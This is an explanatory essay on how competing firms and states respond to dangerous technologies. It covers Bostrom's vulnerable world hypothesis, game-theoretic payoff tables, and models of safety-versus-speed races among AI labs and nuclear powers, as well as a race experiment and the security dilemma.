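# How Uncoordinated Actors with Mixed Motives Respond to Dangerous New Technologies

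## Many actors, mixed motives and nobody in charge

Some technologies can badly hurt people who had no part in developing them. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and engineered pathogens, fuel additives that poison the air and highly capable artificial intelligence raise the same worry. When such a technology becomes possible, the choice to build it, use it or leave it alone usually falls to many actors, meaning any firm, state, laboratory, group or person able to develop, use or block it. These actors want different things, they watch one another, and no authority above them can impose a common plan. What do they do, and when do any of them hold back?

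Actors facing a dangerous new technology have roughly three options. They can race, accepting more risk or cost to arrive before rivals. The United States did this with the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and many of the project's scientists justified their part in it by the danger of a German bomb. Actors can also exploit a hazardous technology for their own ends while others bear much of the harm. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue, while the warming from its emissions spreads over the whole planet. Finally, actors can show restraint by delaying, limiting or giving up a technology they could pursue and have reason to want. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject.

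The same person can do more than one of these. Szilard later joined Albert Einstein in the letter to President Roosevelt that helped start the American bomb project, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People can also continue with a choice after their reasons for it no longer apply, as the Manhattan Project scientists did when they kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat.

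### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's name for a world in which nobody can direct everyone's response is the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features.

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
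- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. A large population of actors, states as well as individuals, has the wide spread of motives that one finds among human beings.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom uses it more broadly, to include states' incomplete control over their own people. Murders happen even in well-run states that forbid them. Society survives this because one murderer can do only limited damage, but more destructive tools could change that. Bostrom also treats anarchy as a matter of degree, which seems right. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and he partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Michael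 Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the first two features define a civilisation mostly by what it lacks. A world can therefore supply some of what is missing in one field and almost none of it in another.

Actors fall into two groups whose motives lead them to behave very differently. Most pursue what they take to be their own interest, such as money, power, status, comfort or convenience, and they respond to prices, penalties and promises. But a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation out of hatred, nihilism, revenge or delusion, even if they suffered greatly for it. Threats of punishment do little to stop them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. His estimate is a guess based on the variety of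 human character.

Ordinary self-interest can do as much harm as the residual, even when nobody wishes anyone ill. Bostrom imagines a private action, open to nearly everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but ruins civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suggests that a saving of perhaps less than 1 per cent would be enough to lead half of them to take it.

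He combines these ideas into the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. A world could be vulnerable in four ways, which differ in whose motives lead to the damage.

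- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and its developers would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate. Nobody's bad motives are at work, only a mistake.
- Type 1: mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as it would if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The apocalyptic residual does the damage.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so, for example because whoever strikes first survives. Ordinary motives such as fear are enough.
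- Type 2b: a great many actors each gain from doing slight harm, and the harms add up to a catastrophe, as in a far more severe version of global warming. The motives are everyday ones such as money and convenience.

The line between an accident and a bad incentive is less clear than the list suggests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but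 Bostrom would classify the case as type 2a because a failure to coordinate would have helped cause it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is in fact vulnerable, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. Nielsen describes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He allows for a continuum of positions between the two. Bostrom looks to much stronger policing and global governance for general protection. But for some technologies, the actors' own incentives may lead them to hold back before any such authority exists. That possibility matters more here, and understanding when it could happen requires two ideas from economics and game theory.

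### Externalities and equilibria

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who takes it. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, an International Monetary Fund primer, that decisions about what to consume, produce or invest in often affect people outside the transaction. When these effects are large, they become one of the main reasons for governments to step in.

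Suppose a process earns its owner 10 and does damage of 100, spread evenly over a hundred people including the owner. The owner compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 1 and proceeds, although the group as a whole loses 90. Similarly, a developer that rushes a dangerous test bears only its own share of the risk, and everyone else bears the rest without having been asked. Some external effects are benefits. Nielsen points out that much of safety is close to a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and markets undersupply such goods.

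Externalities explain much about an actor that decides without regard to rivals. When each actor's best choice depends on what the others do, the central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004) give a test in *The Nash equilibrium*. All the actors announce their choices at the same time, and if nobody then wants to reconsider, the choices form an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

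Holt and Roth also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest as long as the others do. This reading matters most for the semi-anarchic condition because, without a court or police force to enforce it, an agreement to hold back can last only if it is an equilibrium.

### Two payoff tables

In the tables below, two actors, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

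| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing strictly dominates restraint. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one actor gains by switching.

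Trusting B does not make restraint the better choice for A. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever the value of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so A does not need to know B's preferences.

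Real people are less consistent than this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. Holt and Roth report that players in the many experiments since then have often cooperated at least to some degree. Nash commented on the RAND experiment that a game played many times is a different game from one played once. Still, cooperation that is not an equilibrium tends to be hard to sustain, as experiments have also shown.

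If a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to match B, since restraint is worth 3 rather than 2 if B restrains itself, and racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if B races. Neither choice dominates, and there are two equilibria, one in which both restrain themselves and one in which both race. Both actors prefer the first, but each needs some assurance that the other will restrain itself too. Restraint is again worth 3*p* to A, and racing is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half.

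The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, a stag caught together is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing, so each needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag. Restraint is also harder to justify with more actors. If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, then six rivals all hold back about 53 per cent of the time and seven about 48 per cent. With the payoffs in the second table, restraint is therefore the better choice against six rivals but not against seven, even though each rival is quite reliable.

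### Which game, and do the actors know it?

The two tables differ only in what a lone racer gets. That payoff is more likely to look like the 4 if winning brings a large prize and the danger falls mostly on other people. It may look like the 2 if a disaster would ruin the winner too. But actors must estimate this payoff before the technology exists, and they can disagree about it.

Advanced AI is a current example. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it on the ground that racing is not in a state's own interest once one counts its risks and the likelihood that it provokes rivals to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from its supporters' own premise that artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive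 task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their argument assumes that governments are rational and well informed about the stakes. A government that thinks both loss of control and a rival's attack are unlikely could still value racing more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

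In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive both games, and others, from one model of two states. Which game results depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe win, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build the technology at all. Both states pause voluntarily if the harm from a catastrophe would be great enough, and both race if it would be small. Between these extremes, the model produces either an assurance game or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The authors point out that governments act on the harm they perceive, which may be far from the true harm.

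Actors can also misjudge what others want. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, and Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, questioned whether the nuclear arms race should be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. The first study drew on a survey of the United States Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and the second added Australian and Israeli legislators' estimates of the superpowers' preferences. Plous concluded that by then each superpower most preferred mutual arms reductions and most feared disarming alone, but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed. The evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted is indirect, and politicians have reasons to tell a surveyor that they favour disarmament. Plous also accepts that preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

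In terms of the tables, each side has the payoffs of the assurance game but believes the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore expects its rival to race, so it races too, to get 1 instead of 0. Both sides then see the racing they expected, and to an outsider the result looks exactly like a prisoner's dilemma.

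## Racing and the sacrifice of safety

The two payoff tables present racing as a yes-or-no choice, but an actor that races also has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. That decision largely determines how dangerous the race is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled it for teams building AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report 2013, journal article 2016). Their mathematics is not specific to AI and fits any contest in which finishing first is worth a lot and a careless winner can hurt everyone. Several later models of technology races build on it.

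### The basic model

Suppose that *n* teams compete. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ, independently of the others. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score. The team with the highest score builds the technology first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

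Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which helps a lot if capabilities differ by at most half a point, but only a little if they range over ten.

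The level of safety that teams choose depends on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *es*, so the team gains *des*/µ. But it also adds danger in the races it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *d*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, *s* is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

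Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. The more capable team wins, so a team expects to win with probability *x*/µ. If each team's safety is some multiple *k* of its capability, scores rise by 1 − *k* for each unit of capability, and a small cut *d* in safety lets a team beat rivals that are up to *d*/(1 − *k*) more capable. This raises its chance of winning by *d*/((1 − *k*)µ), and each extra win is worth *ekx*. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is *dx*/µ. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), and the same steps for *n* teams give *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). In the example, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

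In the final case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. In the example, the leader's safety equals its lead. Leads average half a point, but any lead beyond one point adds no further safety, so the chance of disaster is slightly above a half, at about 52 per cent.

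The same formulas give the chance of disaster for other values.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ reduce the danger in all three states of knowledge. The number of teams and how much they know have less consistent effects.

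### When rivals and knowledge add danger

An extra rival usually makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the extra rival makes each team less likely to win with its current precautions, so each has less to lose by dropping some of them. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the second team tends to be closer behind the leader when there are more teams, and the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

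Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, at 3, the formulas give a chance of disaster of about 8 per cent for two teams and 17 per cent for five. At µ = 5, they give 3 per cent for two teams and a little over 1 per cent for five. The two risks are equal at a µ of about 3.8. Splitting up a field of developers could therefore make the race safer, but only if capability matters a lot and the developers don't know how capable the others are.

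Less intuitively, safety can fall when teams learn their own capability. A team that doesn't know its capability might be strong enough to win without cutting corners, so it has some reason to be careful. A team that knows it is weak will seldom win unless it cuts corners, so it gains little from caution. In the worked example, every team chooses a safety level of 0.75 when none knows its capability. When teams do know, those with the highest possible capability still choose 0.75, and all the others choose less. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from learning something true. They thought that complete ignorance was not far from the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

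When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the race can become safer or more dangerous. It becomes slightly more dangerous in the first row of the table and safer in the third, where enmity is half as great. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as µ is below about 1.67. Above that it is more dangerous, because under private knowledge the winner takes high risks only if every team is weak, while under public knowledge it is enough for two strong teams to be close in capability. As µ grows, the first situation becomes rare much faster than the second. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in some races and guarding it in others, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their more dependable advice is to reduce enmity, for example through joint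 projects, and usually to encourage teams to merge.

In this model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Success and disaster fix the ends of the payoff scale, so if the disaster becomes worse and nothing else changes, losing to a rival looks milder by comparison and *e* falls. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys. The difference seems to depend on how much an actor thinks its own choice affects the danger. If it expects to suffer the same disaster whoever gets there first, the disaster gives it no reason to wait. In other models, the fear of disaster can stop a race altogether.

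### Luck, waiting and market structure

In the basic model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) keeps the rest of the model, with two states, but gives the lower-scoring state some chance of winning. If one state leads by *k* points, its odds of winning are exp(*mk*) to 1, where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, so neither state has a reason to cut corners. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one that Armstrong and his co-authors described.

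This weakens the case against openness. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. At that value, a lead of a tenth of a point already gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see its rival close behind has less to gain by cutting corners, and states that can see they are far apart compete less. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

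Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since each side may run dangerous tests during the race. In the worked example with no information, giving both sides' precautions equal weight lowers safety and raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 62.5 per cent. A state at maximum enmity cares about its own safety only if it wins, and half of the danger now comes from a rival whose precautions it does not control.

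They illustrate the model with four historical cases, which cover each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its low-priority satellite programme, failed once in December and succeeded two months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. The cases are consistent with the model, but there is only one for each combination, and all four have other possible explanations. The satellite race is also better evidence that a visible rival makes a state hurry than that it makes a state endanger the world.

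*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds an option that both earlier models lack, which is to wait and learn. Two states gradually come to understand a technology, and a state that understands it fully can use it without danger. Before then, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Either state may overtake the other while they wait.

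In this setting, a clear lead no longer guarantees a safer race. A laggard with little chance of success waits, but one that would hate to lose and has a version that might just work may use it before understanding it. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. If the laggard had caught up, it could have reached the same performance with less risk. The leader may then hurry too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

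Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither state acts while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use the powerful version they had been avoiding. Further improvements would reduce the overall danger. These examples describe how well such races can go, because the analysis always picks the equilibrium with the lowest risk, and real states may coordinate less well. More enmity never makes the race safer, which closely matches the basic model.

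Firms can enter a race, leave it or merge more easily than states can. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for each. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

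The critical number of firms also matters for policy, because it determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner. With few firms, they can also leave room for safety, so limiting computing power could do harm in a concentrated industry. With many firms, they add to the danger. Anyone applying these results would need to know whether an industry was above or below the critical number, which depends on how each firm values success and catastrophe. Outsiders can hardly observe those values.

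### How much faster do racing labs go?

The models so far show the direction in which competition pushes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies one scenario, in which three laboratories race through a "takeoff period". The period starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5 per cent, and the lab chooses how to divide the rest.

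Gan models the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate adds up to *H* over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A slower lab spends more months exposed to danger, but it also reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. In Gan's main scenario, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them have at stake, but a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

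A racing lab that delays alone for one more month loses about 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and about 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize fall. It also removes only its own third of the hazard, and its rivals share the benefit without slowing down. It will therefore accept the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would lower *H* by at least three times 0.0275, or 0.0825. A common rule that slows all three labs equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged and reduces the hazard from all of them, so lowering *H* by 0.0025 is enough.

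| Arrangement | Required fall in *H* per month of delay | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the hazard they add | 0.0275 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count a third of the hazard but speed wins no prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
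| A common rule sets one pace | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The contest for the prize and the shared hazard multiply each other, so it is hard to say how much of the danger each one causes. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest eliminates only a further 39 per cent of the difference. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. The claim that commercial rivalry explains most of the danger therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

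In the comparison between 18 and 69 months, only the 69 months are a result of Gan's calculation. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research into stronger models, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out customers' gains from faster progress and the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else, so it is not an estimate of the best pace for society. If a rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best one would take 30 months and still carry a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

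Some inputs determine whether there is a result at all. Gan sets the growth rate of safety knowledge using a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe under a strict safety regime, a figure taken from the same worked example. If knowledge did not grow with time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the risk, so racing labs would not do it and a common rule would not require it. The assumed race is also not an equilibrium if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent.

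If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on stronger models from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Gan shows that rivals respond to a smaller act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their stake, and by speeding up if it is not. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals may not respond at all. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since in their model a firm's credible commitment to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down as well. Whether rivals copy one lab's restraint thus depends on how the market rewards the winner, which neither model estimates from data. Gan also applies this reasoning to the White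 House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but leaves the pace of development to each company.

Publishing everything would have a much larger effect in this model. If each lab released its capabilities findings immediately, all labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would then move the danger and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion, so the labs would choose the pace that a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one.

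This result is compatible with the information hazard in the basic model because the two concern different kinds of openness. In the basic model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can still win by cutting safety, which makes an exact tie the most dangerous case. Under complete publication in Gan's model, a lab cannot turn extra speed into a lead. In practice, labs usually publish late or only in part, which lets them keep some of their lead, and their findings also reach foreign rivals and anyone else who wants to use them. Gan leaves these effects out.

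### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technological race. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

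Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to choose Safe more often than people facing 60 per cent, and they expected each person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent.

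The payoffs may partly explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race with the maximum setback risk at 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10 per cent, and can expect about 99 units. Even players who fully understood the danger therefore had a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

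The group with a maximum of 10 per cent chose Unsafe more often, 64.0 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and its members came from a different mix of countries. About 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum of 60 per cent. The difference in Unsafe choices between this group and the other two is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics, so it is weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

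The researchers then explored the data for other patterns. In the clearest one, players who had just chosen Safe had roughly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered form of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

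The finding in the title of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that players frustrated at being behind take more risks, is less certain. It may well be true, but the experiment gives it only modest support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in the most detailed regression, and players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to choose it. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance without controlling for the player's first-round choice. In simpler regressions, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because that is how they got ahead.

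An evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy successful strategies, reproduces the differences between the groups, but it fits the data best when the players' behaviour is highly random. Unlike in the races that motivate the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Stafford and his co-authors found that their main results hold when the harm is private, so the experiment can still bear on how rivalry affects caution, but it cannot show how people behave when their mistakes would harm others.

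### Does safety cost speed?

Almost all of this work assumes that care slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building artificial general intelligence is faster and easier for a developer that disregards safety. *Against racing to AGI* treats sacrificing some safety for advantage as part of what racing means, and calls the link between racing and risk a central assumption. The basic model builds in the trade-off by subtracting *s* from *c*, and the experiment does so through the extra half step. Because these works all assume that care slows development, their agreement is not evidence that it does.

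Two historical cases offer some support. Stafford and colleagues cite the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil caused over 15,000 deaths. They also describe President Eisenhower's decision to let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. The decision made a quick response more certain, but Eisenhower knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Both are real trade-offs, although the second is between safety and readiness rather than between safety and the speed of invention. Stafford and colleagues concede that the most competitive design may sometimes also be the safest in certain respects, and they claim only that significant trade-offs are common enough to deserve study.

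Suppose the basic model is changed so that complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one. This has the same effect as doubling µ, so the worked example moves from the first row of the earlier table to the last. The chance of disaster falls from 25 per cent to nothing if nobody knows any capability, from 50 to 15 per cent if each team knows its own, and from 52 to 30 per cent if everyone knows all. If safety did not lower the score at all, every team would choose complete safety and enmity would no longer matter. Making precautions less of a handicap could therefore do as much good as reducing enmity between teams, and a developer may find it easier to arrange.

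Gan's labs face a different trade-off. They can't cut safety research to go faster, because the model fixes its share of their computing power. Speed is dangerous because safety knowledge takes time to build up, and in the baseline half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. On this view, a lab could devote a large share of its computing power to safety and still be reckless if it moved too quickly. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs also increase research into stronger models from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, using capacity that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also controls the pace. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

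Neither the models nor the experiment measures how much developers give up for safety in practice. A direct test would compare how quickly similar developers progress with and without a particular precaution, and the difference would probably vary a good deal between precautions. A code that locks a nuclear warhead, for example, does not help it work in a crisis and may delay its use. Research that makes an AI system follow its operators' intentions more reliably could also make the system more useful, in which case even a developer in a hurry would want some of it.

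## Arms races between states

The races modelled so far end when one competitor builds the technology. Arms competition between states seldom has such an end point, because a fleet or a missile force matters only relative to a rival's, and the rival can always add to its own. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments in peacetime by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side has to be responding to the other, so Huntington does not count the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently undertaken without regard to any other power.

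Most states modernise their forces from time to time, so a definition also has to separate a race from ordinary growth. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of both states at once. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) reports that he took 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal, while growth in a race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Spending doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 per cent, seven years at 10 per cent and three years at 25 per cent. Wallace also required the two states to be arming because of each other rather than for domestic reasons, which is much harder to observe than a growth rate.

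A race to invent is a contest to master something new before others do, and the prize may be mainly economic. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent. Military power followed economic growth. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* treats AI as a contest of this kind and argues that military spending on it was far too small at the time for an arms race. A race to invent can also lead to an arms race. The Manhattan Project was a race to invent the atomic bomb, and the superpowers later raced to accumulate bombs and missiles.

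### The security dilemma

States that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this happens because many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, which put Germany's overseas possessions at risk whatever the British government intended. Germany could not have relied on peaceful intentions anyway, since a government cannot bind its successors.

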